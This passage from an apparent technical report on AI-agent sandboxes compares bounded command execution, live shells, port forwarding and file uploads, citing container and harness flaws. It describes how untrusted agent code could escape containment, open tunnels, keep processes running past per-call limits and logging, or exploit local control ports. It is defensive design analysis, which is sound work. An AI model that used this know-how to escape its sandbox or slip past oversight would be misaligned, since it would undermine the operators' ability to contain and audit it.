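| Google Agent Engine Code Execution | Separate create call | `execute_code` | In the response | With each request | Not in `execute_code` | Not in `execute_code` |
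| Strands Agents | Developer supplies the sandbox | `execute_streaming`, `execute_code_streaming` | `read_file` | `write_file`, any time | No | No |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | `sandbox create` | `sandbox exec` | `sandbox download` | `sandbox upload`, any time | Yes | Yes |

Upload is the feature providers are least willing to give up. AgentCore and Strands Agents do without live shells and ports, but both accept new files throughout a session. Allowing uploads is reasonable where "execute" can create the same files anyway.

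Google's hosted code execution combines files and code in one request. The example in Google Cloud's *Code Execution quickstart* sends a short Python program with a file called `input.txt`. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Engine Code Execution*, the whole request or response can be up to 100 MB, and a sandbox can keep its state for up to 14 days. A long lifetime suits agents that return to earlier work, but it also gives an attacker who has taken over a sandbox more time to use it.

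A second Google service comes closer to staged input. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a guest with a command tool, a file tool and no network access by default. The operator lists data sources in the configuration, and the service attaches them with tokens that work only for the listed directories or skills.

A guest can have a shell even if the provider API has only a few methods. Strands Agents can use either Docker or SSH to carry out its six methods. With SSH, the agent has a narrow interface, but the machine behind it still accepts logins from anyone with the right key. Inspect has an optional login for developers who want to examine a sandbox from a terminal or code editor.

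OpenShell is the table's example of a wide interface. NVIDIA's guide covers SSH sessions, direct connections from code editors, port forwarding, web addresses for services in the guest, and copying in both directions. The `sandbox exec` command can run one program and return its exit code, or open an interactive shell if the user is at a terminal. Setting the command's time limit to zero removes the limit.

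AWS sells both designs. In June, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime introduces interactive shells for terminal access* (2026) announced live shells for Runtime, the service that hosts whole agents, but not for Code Interpreter. Runtime can also run one-shot commands with a time limit of up to an hour. AWS's *Shell execution* recommends one-shot commands for automated pipelines and live shells for debugging and exploration.

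### Crabbox's contract for providers without SSH

Crabbox has to work with dozens of sandbox services. For providers that do not offer SSH, its *Delegated Runner Contract* requires a single operation that runs a command. The request contains a compressed archive of the project (or a link to it), the command, a working directory, environment variables and a time limit. The result contains an exit code, optional output and a list of files the run produced.

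Crabbox requires a provider's result to include an exit code, because a "succeeded" status from the provider doesn't prove that the command succeeded. A hosting service may report success because its job ran to completion, even though the tests inside the job failed. Crabbox treats a missing or malformed result as a failure of the provider. This guards against mistaking the job's status for the command's, but not against a forged result.

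The adapter, the code that connects Crabbox to a particular provider, must check the archive's size before it creates anything that costs money, and must remove the provider's credentials from the environment variables it forwards. It must also reject any option the provider cannot support instead of quietly doing something else. The options it normally rejects include SSH, remote desktops and browser-based code editors. For providers that share Crabbox's common sandbox code, such as E2B, a failed clean-up counts as an error even if the command succeeded, because a guest may still be running at the user's expense.

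Crabbox's *Provider Reference* lists 79 built-in providers. Crabbox connects to 44 of them over SSH. Another 31, about 39% of the total, are "delegated run" providers, which run commands themselves without Crabbox's usual SSH connection. The remaining four only let Crabbox inspect or stop a service.

The count covers integrations in one tool and doesn't measure how many people use each service. "Delegated run" describes how Crabbox connects to a provider, which may have a wider interface of its own. Islo, one of the 31, has its own SSH login. By contrast, Cloudflare Dynamic Workers runs code modules without a shell, SSH or copying of project files.

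## Interactive shells and live streams

An SSH login and an "execute" operation can both start the shell program bash in a guest, but only the login keeps a connection open for keystrokes and screen output.

### How a live shell works

In the guest, the connection normally ends at a *pseudo-terminal*, a software version of a keyboard-and-screen terminal. The Linux manual page *pty(7)* describes it as a pair of virtual devices with a two-way channel between them. Bash uses one device as if it were a physical terminal, and another program uses the second to send input and read output. If that program writes the character for Ctrl-C, the kernel interrupts the running command.

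arcbox-vm, a manager for Firecracker sandboxes, has a guest agent that handles both live shells and single commands. According to the source code in Docs.rs' *arcbox-vm 0.4.9*, the host's first message contains the command, environment variables, a working directory, a time limit and a flag that requests a terminal. If the flag is set, a session runs as follows:

1. The guest agent creates a pseudo-terminal and sets its size, by default 80 columns by 24 rows.
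2. It starts the command with its input, normal output and error output all attached to the terminal.
3. The host sends input messages, and the guest agent writes their raw bytes to the terminal.
4. The host sends a resize message whenever the user changes the window, so that full-screen programs can redraw.
5. The guest agent reads up to 4,096 bytes at a time from the terminal and sends them to the host as output messages.
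6. After the host closes the input and the program ends, the guest agent sends an exit code.

If the program is bash, steps 3 to 5 continue for as many commands as the user types. The exit code at the end is bash's, and there are no separate messages for individual commands.

Kubernetes works similarly. The `exec` command in its command-line tool, kubectl, runs a program in a container. According to the Kubernetes design document *KEP-4006*, kubectl sends an HTTP request to turn the connection into a two-way stream. Input, output, error output and resize messages then share the connection, each with an extra byte to identify its type. The protocol had no structured way to return an exit code until its fourth version, and no signal for the end of the input until its fifth. The stream passes through the cluster's API server and then the *kubelet*, the program that manages containers on each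 machine, so both need code to forward it.

### From live shell to bounded command

| Step | Live shell | Bounded execution |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Covers a connection | Covers one program and its arguments |
| Input | Keystrokes at any time | Complete when the request arrives |
| Output | Terminal bytes, with normal and error output mixed | Separate fields, each with a size limit |
| Time limit | On the connection, if there is one | On every command |
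| Exit code | One for the session | One for every command |
| Log | Start and end of the connection, perhaps with a recording | Every command and its outcome |

Many real interfaces are somewhere in between. If the caller doesn't request a terminal, arcbox-vm's guest agent connects the command to ordinary pipes and keeps normal and error output separate. It also enforces the time limit, which it ignores for terminal sessions. But it kills only the process it started, so any program that process launched can keep running. It does not cap total output, and it still accepts input while the command runs.

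A caller could therefore start bash without a terminal and send it one command after another. Text editors would not work properly, but for most other purposes this is a live shell. To rule out live shells, a provider has to close the input channel as well as leave out the pseudo-terminal. It can close the channel by accepting a command's input only in the original request.

One-way streaming delivers a command's output as it appears but accepts no input. Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, can run commands in the Firecracker microVMs of the hosting company Vercel. According to Mastra's *VercelMicroVMSandbox*, callers can receive output while a command runs, but Vercel's software library has no channel for sending input to the command, so Mastra's function for doing so raises an error. A developer can watch a long test run and stop it early, but cannot respond if the program prompts for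 input.

Streaming output adds less attack surface than a live shell because it needs no code to handle keystrokes or terminal resizing. The provider still has to keep a connection open and enforce an output limit during the stream. The caller also receives text before it's known whether the command will succeed, which matters if the caller acts on partial results.

### Control characters in the operator's terminal

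A terminal program treats some of the bytes it receives as instructions. Sequences that start with the escape character can change the text colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. In a live shell, hostile code in the guest can choose the bytes that reach the user's terminal, so it can overwrite a line the user has already read or imitate a prompt from the user's own computer.

kubectl had a flaw of this class, CVE-2021-25743. As NVD's *CVE-2021-25743 Detail* (2022) explains, kubectl printed data from the cluster without neutralizing the escape and control sequences in it. The affected data included free-text fields in Events, which are records of what has happened in a cluster. The severity score was 3.0 out of 10, partly because an attack is difficult, depends on a user's action and exposes no confidential data.

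Leadbeater (2022), in *Escape terminal special characters in kubectl*, fixed the flaw by replacing the escape character with the visible text `^[`. The patch also replaces the carriage return with visible text, because that character moves the cursor to the start of the line, letting new text cover old text. GitHub's *GHSA-F9JG-8P32-2F55* (2022) lists 1.26.0-alpha.3 as the first fixed version.

The flaw affected ordinary one-way output such as tables and event lists, so a provider cannot eliminate this class of flaw by leaving out live shells. A developer who prints a bounded command's output in a terminal runs the same risk. But a program can neutralize the escape sequences in bounded output without breaking anything. Leadbeater's patch covers kubectl's tables, event lists and object descriptions, but not `kubectl exec`, where a filter would break full-screen editors, which use the same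 sequences to draw the screen.

Sandbox providers and harness developers can be stricter than kubectl by allowing only printable characters, tabs and line breaks in anything a person will read in a terminal, and they can keep the original bytes in a file. The people at risk are mostly developers who read an AI agent's logs in a terminal, because the agent itself has no terminal to attack.

### One check per connection

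A control plane usually checks a user's permission only when a live shell opens. If an administrator withdraws that permission a minute later, the user can keep running commands until the connection closes. With bounded execution, the user's next request fails, and a command already running can continue only until its time limit, which is 300 seconds in the example specification.

The permission check at the start of a stream can also go wrong, as it did in Kubernetes. A Kubernetes role grants "verbs" on resources, where `get` normally permits reading and `create` permits making something new. The API server derives the verb from the HTTP method, so a GET request needs `get` and a POST request needs `create`. Running a command in a container is more than reading, and kubectl used to open its streams with POST, which required `create`.

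Kubernetes then began moving kubectl to WebSockets, a standard for two-way connections that more proxies support. WebSocket connections must open with a GET request. According to the design document, roles that granted only `get` therefore "unexpectedly" let users run commands, attach to running programs and forward ports. kubectl has used WebSockets for `exec` by default since version 1.30.

Other programs had already used WebSockets to run commands. Red Hat's *Bug 2153802* covers the same behaviour in OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, where the web console depended on it. Red Hat had documented that `get` was enough to run commands, and advised administrators to remove every verb from the "exec" permission of users who should not have access. OpenShift also had an extra check that stopped users from running commands in containers they would not be allowed to create. Kubernetes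 does not run such checks on GET requests, so commands sent over WebSockets skipped it.

*When Is Read Only Not Read Only* (raesene, 2024) gives an example of documented behaviour that can still mislead people. A role called "pod-reader" looks harmless because it has only the verbs `get`, `list` and `watch`, but the resources it covers include "exec" and port forwarding.

Kubernetes corrected the mismatch by making the API server also require `create` permission for WebSocket requests to run a command, attach to a program or forward a port. Kubernetes' *feature gates* reference lists this check as on by default since version 1.35. Administrators can still switch it off while they update their roles, but Kubernetes plans to make it permanent in version 1.38.

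The kubelet had the same mismatch, but with a broader permission. Kubernetes (2026) explains that monitoring tools needed a permission called `nodes/proxy` to read basic metrics from a machine. The same permission allows running commands in any container on that machine, and early in 2026 researchers showed that its `get` form was enough to run them. Commands sent this way are also not logged.

The kubelet fix differs from the API server's. Version 1.36 makes separate permissions for metrics, logs and health checks a permanent feature, so monitoring tools no longer need `nodes/proxy`. That permission still works, for compatibility, so a cluster remains exposed until its administrators replace it in their roles. Dozens of widely used installation packages grant it by default.

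These flaws came from the streaming connection and did not require an interactive session. `kubectl exec` uses the same kind of connection to run a single command such as `date`. A provider that sends bounded commands over WebSockets could make the same mistake. An ordinary request with its own "execute" permission avoids it. A fixed API can still have coarse permissions, though. AWS, for example, covers nine operations with a single permission.

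### What a log can show

When a user in a live shell presses the up arrow and then Enter to repeat the previous command, a recording of the input contains only three bytes for the arrow key and one for Enter, which don't identify the command. The command's text appears in the output when bash redraws the line, but hostile code in the guest can forge that output. A full recording will also capture any password or access token the user types.

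An investigator can search a log of bounded commands for every use of a particular program without replaying hours of terminal output, but the log doesn't show everything the program did. An entry for `python3 /input/check.py` is much more useful if the log also includes the hash of `check.py`, so the investigator can find the exact code.

### Terminal code in the container runtime

In arcbox-vm, the guest agent creates the pseudo-terminal inside the microVM, so a bug in that code gives little to an attacker who already controls the guest. Containers are riskier because a runtime such as runc, which often has administrator rights on the host, sets up the terminal among files that the attacker may be able to change.

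One of the three runc flaws from 2025, CVE-2025-52565, was in this set-up code. GitHub's *GHSA-QW9X-CQR3-WC7R* (2025) classes it as a race condition that lets an attacker substitute a link for a file. When a container has a console, runc makes its pseudo-terminal available under a second name, `/dev/console`. It did this before protecting sensitive kernel files, and did not properly check that the source was still a terminal. An attacker could get write access to one of those files and use it to crash the host or escape from the container.

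runc's developers fixed the flaw in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. runc now verifies the terminal device before using it, and obtains the terminal directly from the kernel where it can, instead of looking it up by name. Aleksa Sarai, who maintains runc, had added the necessary kernel feature in 2017, but at the time it seemed impractical to use in runc.

This flaw is reasonably good evidence for leaving out terminals, but the risk depends on which images a provider runs. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that an attack requires starting a container with custom mount settings, which could come from an untrusted image or build file. A provider that boots only images it trusts therefore faces much less risk.

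The advisory also covers the other two runc flaws from 2025, neither of which involves a console. One of them, CVE-2025-31133, has a very similar cause in the code that hides sensitive files from containers, which runc needs with or without a terminal. All three flaws could lead to a full escape, and leaving out terminals would have prevented only one. Sarai suggests a broader protection that maps the container's administrator account to an unprivileged user on the host. This blocks the most serious effects of the console flaw.

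### SSH servers and keys

A provider that offers SSH must run a server that accepts logins, either in each guest or at a shared gateway. It must also distribute users' keys and revoke them when people leave. Each server has its own key, which lets users confirm they have reached the right machine. With short-lived guests, users may see unfamiliar server keys so often that they stop checking them.

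An attacker with administrator rights in the guest also controls the server there and can replace it with a version that records everything the user types. SSH logins can carry port forwarding too, unless the provider disables it.

*Agent forwarding* is particularly dangerous when a user connects to an untrusted guest. An SSH agent is a program on the user's computer that holds SSH keys. Forwarding lets a user who has logged in to one machine use those keys to log in to another without copying them. While the connection is open, an administrator on the first machine can use the keys too. If that machine is a hostile guest, whoever controls it could log in to the user's other servers. OpenSSH, the most common SSH implementation, leaves agent forwarding off by default.

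boxd, a company that rents out microVMs, lets customers switch SSH off for a machine and continue to run commands and transfer files through its API. SSH is on by default, even for machines that the customer marks as isolated. Isolation does remove other routes to the customer's systems, including stored logins for AI agents and a link to the customer's laptop. boxd recommends turning SSH off as an additional step for code that the customer trusts even less.

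### What developers lose

An interactive debugger pauses a program and waits for instructions, so a developer who can't send any has to decide in advance what to inspect. An installer that prompts for confirmation may hang until it times out, or fail because its input is empty. Full-screen editors and process viewers need a terminal.

Many of these programs have a non-interactive mode. Installers can often accept every default, debuggers can run a prepared list of commands, and process viewers can print a single snapshot. These modes work well when the developer knows what to look for. Live diagnosis is harder to replace, because the developer chooses each check based on what the last one showed. A developer with a stuck program might look at its open files, then its network connections, and then a particular thread.

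The lack of a terminal can also hide useful output. Many programs send each line immediately when connected to a terminal, but collect several thousand bytes before sending anything through a pipe. If the provider kills such a program at its time limit, the last lines, which often explain the problem, may never arrive. Developers who know about this behaviour can usually turn it off.

The loss affects people who maintain a service as well as those who write code in it, as Anthropic's engineers found with their original containers.

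### Substitutes for a live shell

Background jobs replace much of what people do with a second terminal window. With Vercel's sandboxes, a caller can start a web server in the background, read its output and later kill it. The sandbox shuts down after five minutes by default, or after up to five hours on paid plans, so a forgotten job cannot run forever.

If the provider lets processes keep running after a call ends, background jobs need no new operations. The caller uses "execute" to start a job that writes to a log file, and again to read the end of the file. Dedicated operations are more convenient but add surface. With the invented weights from the earlier comparison of Provider A and Provider B, operations to start a job, read its log and stop it would score 3.00, 3.00 and 1.00. They would add 7.00 to the methods score, compared with 3.00 for the live shell.

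That comparison is a little unfair to background jobs because it counts a live shell as one method, even though the shell has to handle typing, resizing, output and disconnection. Still, it shows that removing the shell may leave a provider with more operations. In that case, the benefit comes from clearer checks and logs.

Persistent interpreter state is a closer substitute for a debugger. The guest keeps one Python process running, so a variable from one request is still available in the next. A developer can load a large dataset once and then examine it in later requests. The host needs little or no extra code, because every exchange is still a request and a reply. The main drawback is that requests now depend on each other. A log entry such as `print(total)` is hard to interpret without the earlier entries, and hostile code in one request can change what a familiar function does in later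 ones.

Temporary access gives a named person a live shell on a particular guest for a limited period, usually with a recording. During that period, the shell's full attack surface returns, including the risk to the user's terminal. Outside that period, the shell code remains in the provider's systems, but an attacker has to get past the approval step to reach it. The provider must close the connection when the period ends, because an open shell may keep running after the permission expires.

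A developer can also debug a copy of the guest. boxd says it can copy a running machine in under 200 milliseconds. The developer can open a shell in the copy, stop programs and change files while the original keeps running undisturbed. Copies of an isolated boxd machine are always isolated too, so copying does not let the code reach the customer's other machines. Network access is a separate setting, which the developer should check on the copy.

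A shell in a copy has the same attack surface as one in the original, since it can send the same control characters to the developer's terminal and the copy contains the same user data and secrets. Copying mainly protects the original job from mistakes made during debugging. A provider could reduce the remaining risk by removing secrets before it makes the copy and deleting the copy after an hour, but secrets in a running program's memory are hard to find and remove.

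### Whether repeated commands amount to a shell

Inside the guest, a caller that can "execute" any command as often as it likes has about as much power as one with a live shell. Files persist between calls, and the caller can inspect each result before choosing the next command. Most AI agents work this way anyway.

Callers can use interactive programs without a live shell through tmux, a common Linux tool that keeps a terminal session running in the background. One call can start a debugger inside tmux, a second can type a line into it, and a third can return the current screen as text. This is slow for a person, who would have to wait for a reply after every few keystrokes, but practical for an agent.

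But the provider still limits, authorizes and logs each call separately. It can also pause an agent that starts behaving strangely by refusing its next call.

These controls are weaker when programs outlive the calls that started them. A debugger in tmux can run for hours even if each call lasts less than a second, and the log may contain only requests to type a few characters. AgentCore kills every process when a call ends, so the time limit applies to the work as well as to the call. A provider that allows background jobs has to set a time limit on each job or rely on the guest's lifetime.

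## Port forwarding and exposed services

An agent that has built a web application usually starts it as a background job. Suppose the agent runs a development server, which serves the unfinished pages, on port 3000 of the guest. (A port is a numbered address at which a program accepts network connections.) The developer's browser runs outside the guest, so it can't load the pages until someone opens a path to that port.

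### Four ways to open a path

| Form | Who starts the connection | Who can reach what |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding to the host's loopback address | A program on the host, usually a browser | Programs on the host can reach guest port 3000 |
| Public preview URL | A visitor's browser, anywhere | Anyone with the URL can reach guest port 3000 |
| Reverse forward | A program in the guest | Programs in the guest can reach one chosen service on the host |
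| Automatic forwarding | A program on the host | Programs on the host can reach every port the guest opens |

To open a sandboxed application in a browser, the developer runs `sbx ports my-sandbox --publish 8080:3000` on the host and then visits `http://localhost:8080`, according to Docker's *Develop and test locally*. By default, Docker uses the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 or `localhost`, which accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. The developer can name another host address instead, according to Docker's *sbx ports*. That could open the application to a whole office network.

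A preview URL is a web address that leads to a server in the guest. The hosting company Cloudflare provides these URLs through tunnels (Cloudflare, 2026). A program called cloudflared runs inside the guest and connects outwards to Cloudflare, which sends visitors' requests back over the same connection. By default, the address is a random name under trycloudflare.com, and the developer doesn't need an account. Customers can also choose a lasting name under their own domain, such as `my-app-preview.example.com`.

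Hostile code could run such a tunnel by itself if egress is open, because cloudflared needs only an outgoing connection.

A reverse forward lets an agent reach a service on the developer's machine, such as a language model served on port 11434. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent can call the model at `host.docker.internal` once the developer has allowed `localhost:11434` in the network policy. A proxy on the host makes the final connection, so the request appears to come from the same machine as the model server.

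SideKernel's automatic forwarding needs no command. In an example from Prasakis, a Python server on guest port 4000 becomes available on the host's loopback address once the guest agent detects the new port.

### Hostile pages at trusted addresses

Code in the guest decides what port 3000 returns, so a page may become malicious even if the agent's first version was harmless. Forwarded to `localhost:8080`, the page looks like one of the developer's own projects, and they may type a real password into it. Browsers stop a page on one port from reading pages on another, but they don't separate cookies by port. If another tool on the developer's computer has set a login cookie for `localhost`, the browser may send that cookie to the guest.

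Serving previews from a company's own domain can expose employees' login cookies. Some companies set one cookie for the whole domain so that a single login works on every internal site. When an employee opens `my-app-preview.example.com`, the browser may send that cookie to the code in the guest. Hosting previews on a separate domain prevents this, although the guest can still serve a convincing fake login page.

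The forwarding software can also leak cookies itself. code-server, which runs the VS Code editor on a server and displays it in a browser, can forward requests to local ports. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-47269* (2025) describes a flaw in how code-server checked the destination of these requests. A crafted link could send a request, with the user's session cookie, to an attacker's domain. The attacker could then use the cookie to log in to code-server and control the machine as that user. Version 4.99.4 fixed the flaw.

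A public URL also makes the guest a web host. An attacker who controls the guest can serve malware or a fake bank login page from the provider's domain, and the provider has to find and remove the content. If browsers or mail filters block the domain in the meantime, other customers' previews may stop working.

Providers differ on whether exposed ports require authentication by default. Cloudflare warns that the preview URLs for exposed ports are public unless the developer adds authentication. Azure's *Expose ports* describes "anonymous" ports, which are public web routes into a guest. Daytona requires authentication unless the customer marks the sandbox as public.

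### Services that trust local connections

Databases, model servers and control panels on a developer's computer often skip the login for local requests, on the assumption that only the owner can make them. A reverse forward breaks this assumption by letting code in the sandbox send requests that appear local. Docker limits which services are exposed by making the developer allow each port separately.

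DeepSeek Harness, a program that runs coding agents, had a local control port with no login. According to OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533*, a sandboxed agent could use the flaw to escape its restrictions, and an outsider who reached the port through a tunnel or port forward could control the agent. Forkast dates the fix to 27 August 2026, three days after OX Security reported the flaw.

Forwarding also encourages a risky habit. Docker and Azure both tell developers to make the server listen on all the guest's network addresses, because forwarding doesn't work if the server listens only on the guest's loopback address. This does little harm in an isolated guest, but running the same start command on a laptop can open the server to everyone on the local network.

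Cua's computer-server, which lets AI agents control a desktop, listened on all addresses by default and in some configurations required no login. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-86121* (2026), anyone who could reach the server could run commands. Version 0.3.42 fixed the flaw.

A forwarding operation gives especially broad access if it accepts any destination. In Lima, a tool for running Linux virtual machines, the guest agent's tunnel operation connected to any address the caller named. It ran with administrator rights and did not check who was calling. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53657* explains that an ordinary user in the guest could gain administrator rights there this way, though the host was not affected. This matters less in sandboxes where the untrusted code already runs as an administrator.

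### Connections with no further checks

When a developer publishes port 3000, the approval applies to whatever program is listening on that port, so the agent can later stop the application and start something else there. Docker publishes the port again after every restart until the developer unpublishes it or removes the sandbox.

Crabbox's *ports* explains that CodeSandbox, one of the two services whose ports Crabbox can publish, has no operation for closing a port, so the user has to stop the process listening on it inside the guest. Hostile code could start that process again.

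A single connection can also last for hours. Development servers commonly use WebSockets to refresh the page when the code changes, and the browser keeps that connection open while the page is open. The sandbox company Blaxel ends connections after 15 minutes and advises developers to make their tools reconnect automatically, according to its *Preview URL*. An attacker's program can reconnect too, so this cap doesn't limit the total period of access.

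Port forwarding can give users a live shell even when the sandbox has no SSH server. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for managing long-running sandboxes, has an example guest set up this way. According to the project's guide, *gVisor*, the guest runs VS Code as a web application on port 13337, and the editor includes a terminal. In the guide's sample log, the editor's own login is switched off, so anyone who can reach that port has an interactive shell, which the provider carries as ordinary web traffic.

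### Flaws in the networking code

Some virtual machine monitors connect a guest to the network through an ordinary program on the host, which reads the guest's packets and opens matching connections of its own. This is called *user-mode networking*, and it needs no administrator rights on the host. QEMU can do this with the libslirp library, which also handles forwarded ports.

Pandit (2020), in *Bug 1791551 (CVE-2020-7039)*, reported a heap buffer overflow in libslirp, where the program writes past the end of memory it has reserved. The bug was in a routine with special handling for IRC (an old chat system) and a few other protocols. A guest could use it to crash QEMU or possibly run code on the host with QEMU's privileges. Three weeks later, P J P (2020), in *CVE-2020-8608 QEMU*, reported another out-of-bounds access in the same routine, caused by unsafe text formatting.

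Patches fixed both flaws. Few sandboxes need special support for IRC, however, and a note in Canonical's *CVE-2020-7039* suggests that disabling the routine might have been better.

Another memory flaw followed in 2026, in libslirp's handling of "urgent data", a rarely used feature of TCP. Debian's *CVE-2026-9539* describes it as an out-of-bounds read that could leak gigabytes of the host process's memory. The attacker needs elevated privileges in the guest, which coding agents often have. Version 4.9.2 of libslirp fixed the flaw, and Ubuntu's *USN-8550-1* (2026) lists corrected packages for three Ubuntu releases.

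Current agent sandboxes still use user-mode networking. Microsoft's *Network and Isolation* describes one, Quicksand, which is built on QEMU's version. By default, Quicksand blocks internet access but supports file sharing over a network protocol, so the guest can presumably still send packets to the networking code on the host.

The libslirp flaws are weaker evidence against port forwarding than they may seem, because the library also processes the guest's outgoing connections. A provider that dropped forwarding but kept libslirp would probably still have been exposed to all three flaws. To put such code out of the guest's reach, a provider has to remove the virtual network card, as Tracekit Box does.

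A 2026 flaw in Apple's container tool, by contrast, was in the forwarding code. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-64773* (2026), the host's forwarding process stored a client's incoming data without limit while it waited for a connection to the container, so an attacker who could reach the published port might exhaust the host's memory. Without port forwarding, the attacker would have had no port to connect to. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw.

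A safer programming language prevents only some of these problems. gvisor-tap-vsock, a replacement for libslirp, is written in Go, which checks memory bounds automatically. But Mondoo's *RHSA-2026:17084* lists fixes for memory exhaustion and faulty address parsing in the Go code that gvisor-tap-vsock relies on.

Configuration mistakes are a separate risk. Podman, a container manager, used a forwarding program whose control interface was available on all the host's network addresses. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2021-4024*, an outsider could use that interface to forward ports into Podman's virtual machine and reach private services there.

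### How current products open ports

| Product | How a port becomes reachable | Who chooses the port |
|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | Automatically, when a program in the guest opens it | Code in the guest |
| Docker Sandboxes | By a host command, when creating the guest or later | The developer |
| Microsandbox, SmolVM, Shuru | By an option set before the guest starts | The developer, in advance |
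| Quicksand | By a list in the request that creates the guest | The calling program, in advance |
| Agent Sandbox with gVisor or Kata Containers | Through a router | The person or program making the request |

Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent will use SideKernel's automatic forwarding to offer hostile services to the host. The paper gives no countermeasure and says that SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

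If the developer's database normally uses port 5432 but isn't running, code in the guest could open that port. An application on the host might then send the database password to the guest.

Docker prevents hostile code from choosing which ports open on the host, because a container's port opens there only when the developer publishes it. Prasakis rates the publishing command "frictionless", a label for tasks that take one or two extra steps. SideKernel saves the developer those steps but lets hostile code choose the ports, which is a poor trade for a sandbox that treats the agent as an adversary.

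Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru, three open-source microVM sandboxes, are less convenient because developers have to declare ports when they start the guest. A developer who learns later that the application uses port 3000 has to restart it. But this design fits a fixed provider API best, because the control plane can check the ports along with the rest of the "create" request, and an attacker who later takes over the guest can't add more.

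Agent Sandbox uses a router because Kubernetes' usual port-forwarding command doesn't work with gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Both keep the guest's network stack separate from the host kernel's, where the command looks for the port. Each request to the router specifies the guest in one header and the port in another.

Browsers don't add these headers, so according to the guide, developers should install an extension that does, although the extension can see their traffic. Because the port is set in each request, the router can reach more ports than one limited to ports declared in advance.

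### Substitutes under a fixed API

The simplest substitute is to test the application from inside the guest. In the example specification, the caller could stage a script called `test_site.sh` and run it with one request:

```json
{"op": "execute", "guest": "g-7f3a",
 "argv": ["bash", "/input/test_site.sh"],
 "timeout_ms": 60000, "output_limit": 65536}
```

The script starts the development server, waits until port 3000 responds, and opens the page in a headless browser. The script then clicks through a list of test steps, saves a screenshot and stops the server. The caller reads the screenshot and the server's log as named outputs. All web traffic stays inside the guest.

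This works well for checks that someone can write down in advance, such as whether a form rejects an empty address. It can't test anything that needs a connection from outside, such as a payment company's notification that a customer has paid. It also gives little information about how the application behaves on the developer's own phone.

A browser inside the guest adds risk if it can load outside pages. The Cloud Agent feature of Cursor, a code editor, ran a local endpoint in its guests that required no login. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613* explains that a hostile web page in the guest's browser could connect to this endpoint, run code and reach the session's files and credentials. Cursor fixed the flaw on 31 March 2026 by requiring authentication. Services inside a guest therefore need logins even if the provider forwards no ports.

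Like every other reply from the guest, screenshots are untrusted. Hostile code can fake one or draw a prompt injection into it.

Screenshots are of limited use to a person trying out a web application. They want to scroll, press the back button, see what happens when they mistype a date, and notice whether a menu feels slow. An AI agent can do some of this one click and one screenshot at a time, much as it can use a debugger through tmux, but working that way is too slow for a person.

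An authenticated router lets people try the application themselves. The caller declares port 3000 when it creates the guest, and the router forwards requests only from logged-in visitors and only to declared ports. The router should remove the visitor's login cookie before forwarding a request, because otherwise the guest could steal the cookie.

Several products have parts of this design. In Lens' *Exposed ports*, the request that creates a sandbox can declare port 8080 under the name "web" with private authentication. Cloudflare's `exposePort()` sends each request through the customer's own program on Cloudflare's servers, and Cloudflare recommends it for customers who want to add authentication there.

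Daytona's standard preview URLs need a token that covers the whole sandbox and can't be revoked. A signed URL covers only one port and can be revoked before it expires. It is the better choice for sharing, but its token is part of the address, so anyone who has the link can use it until it expires or is revoked.

A router controls who can visit a page, but the visitor's browser still runs whatever code the guest sends. The provider also has to maintain the forwarding code and its open connections. A router for web traffic can't connect a developer's ordinary database program to a database in the guest.

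A provider that adds a router has therefore brought back a narrow form of port forwarding. The strict design avoids this, but a developer who wants to try the application may then download the project and run the untrusted code on their own laptop, which is usually worse than forwarding a port.

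## Uploading and copying files

A developer has to copy files into the guest before an agent can work on an existing project, and copy the project out to run it on a laptop. Some of the most serious flaws in container tools and agent sandboxes have been in the code that moves files, though a copy command looks harmless next to a live shell.

### Ways to move a file

| Method | Program that handles the untrusted data | What it handles | Privileges |
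|---|---|---|---|
| Write call | Guest agent | One path and the file's bytes | The guest agent's, often administrator in the guest |
| Archive going in | Unpacking program in the guest | Names, links, permissions and contents of many files | Usually the guest agent's |
| Archive coming out | Unpacking program on the caller's machine | The same, but written by the guest | The caller's |
| Shared folder | File server on the host | Every request to open, read, rename or link a file | Those of the user who runs the virtual machine |
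| Provider-run clone | Git, in the guest or on the provider's server | Data from the repository's server | Those of the account running Git, plus any repository token |

An archive packs many files into one, and `tar` is the usual Linux program for making and unpacking archives. Archives can contain *symbolic links*, which are small files that hold the path of another file. A program that opens a link normally gets the file at that path. A link to `/etc/passwd` leads to the guest's copy when a program inside a microVM follows it, but to the host's copy when a program on the host does. Most of the flaws below come from host programs following links that the guest controls.

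Crabbox's *Crownest Provider* explains that Crabbox uploads the project as an archive to an address supplied by Crownest, a hosted sandbox service. The developer gets streamed output and an exit code but can't download files through Crabbox, so the developer's machine never has to unpack anything from the guest.

To clone a project, the provider fetches it from a repository server. The caller doesn't have to upload the project, but the provider has to protect an access token. Daytona's clone code did not verify the server's TLS certificate, which proves that the client has reached the right server. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54323*, an attacker who intercepted the connection could capture the Git credentials and put altered code in the sandbox. Version 0.185.0 fixed the flaw.

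### Risks of copying in

Project folders often contain a file of passwords and access tokens that the developer has told Git to ignore. If a tool copies the whole folder, any code in the guest can read that file. A fresh clone omits ignored files but includes any secret that someone committed and later deleted. Some projects don't run without their ignored files, so Docker added a `.worktreeinclude` setting that lets developers choose which ones to include, according to the release notes *docker/sbx-releases v0.28.0*.

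An upload can also overwrite files that privileged software in the guest trusts, such as a start-up script or the guest agent's own program. If "execute" runs commands as an ordinary user but the upload code writes files as an administrator, a misled AI agent outside the guest could use upload to gain rights that "execute" would not give it. If "execute" already has administrator rights, upload gives the agent no extra rights.

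Compressed archives can exhaust storage. Gzip can shrink a file of zeros about a thousandfold, so a 100 MB archive might expand to 100 GB. A size limit on the upload doesn't prevent this, so the unpacking program has to count bytes as it writes them and stop at a limit. It also needs a limit on the number of files. A fixed-size disk for each guest confines the damage to that guest, whereas disks that grow on demand can fill the host's storage and stop other customers' guests.

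### Four fixes for kubectl cp

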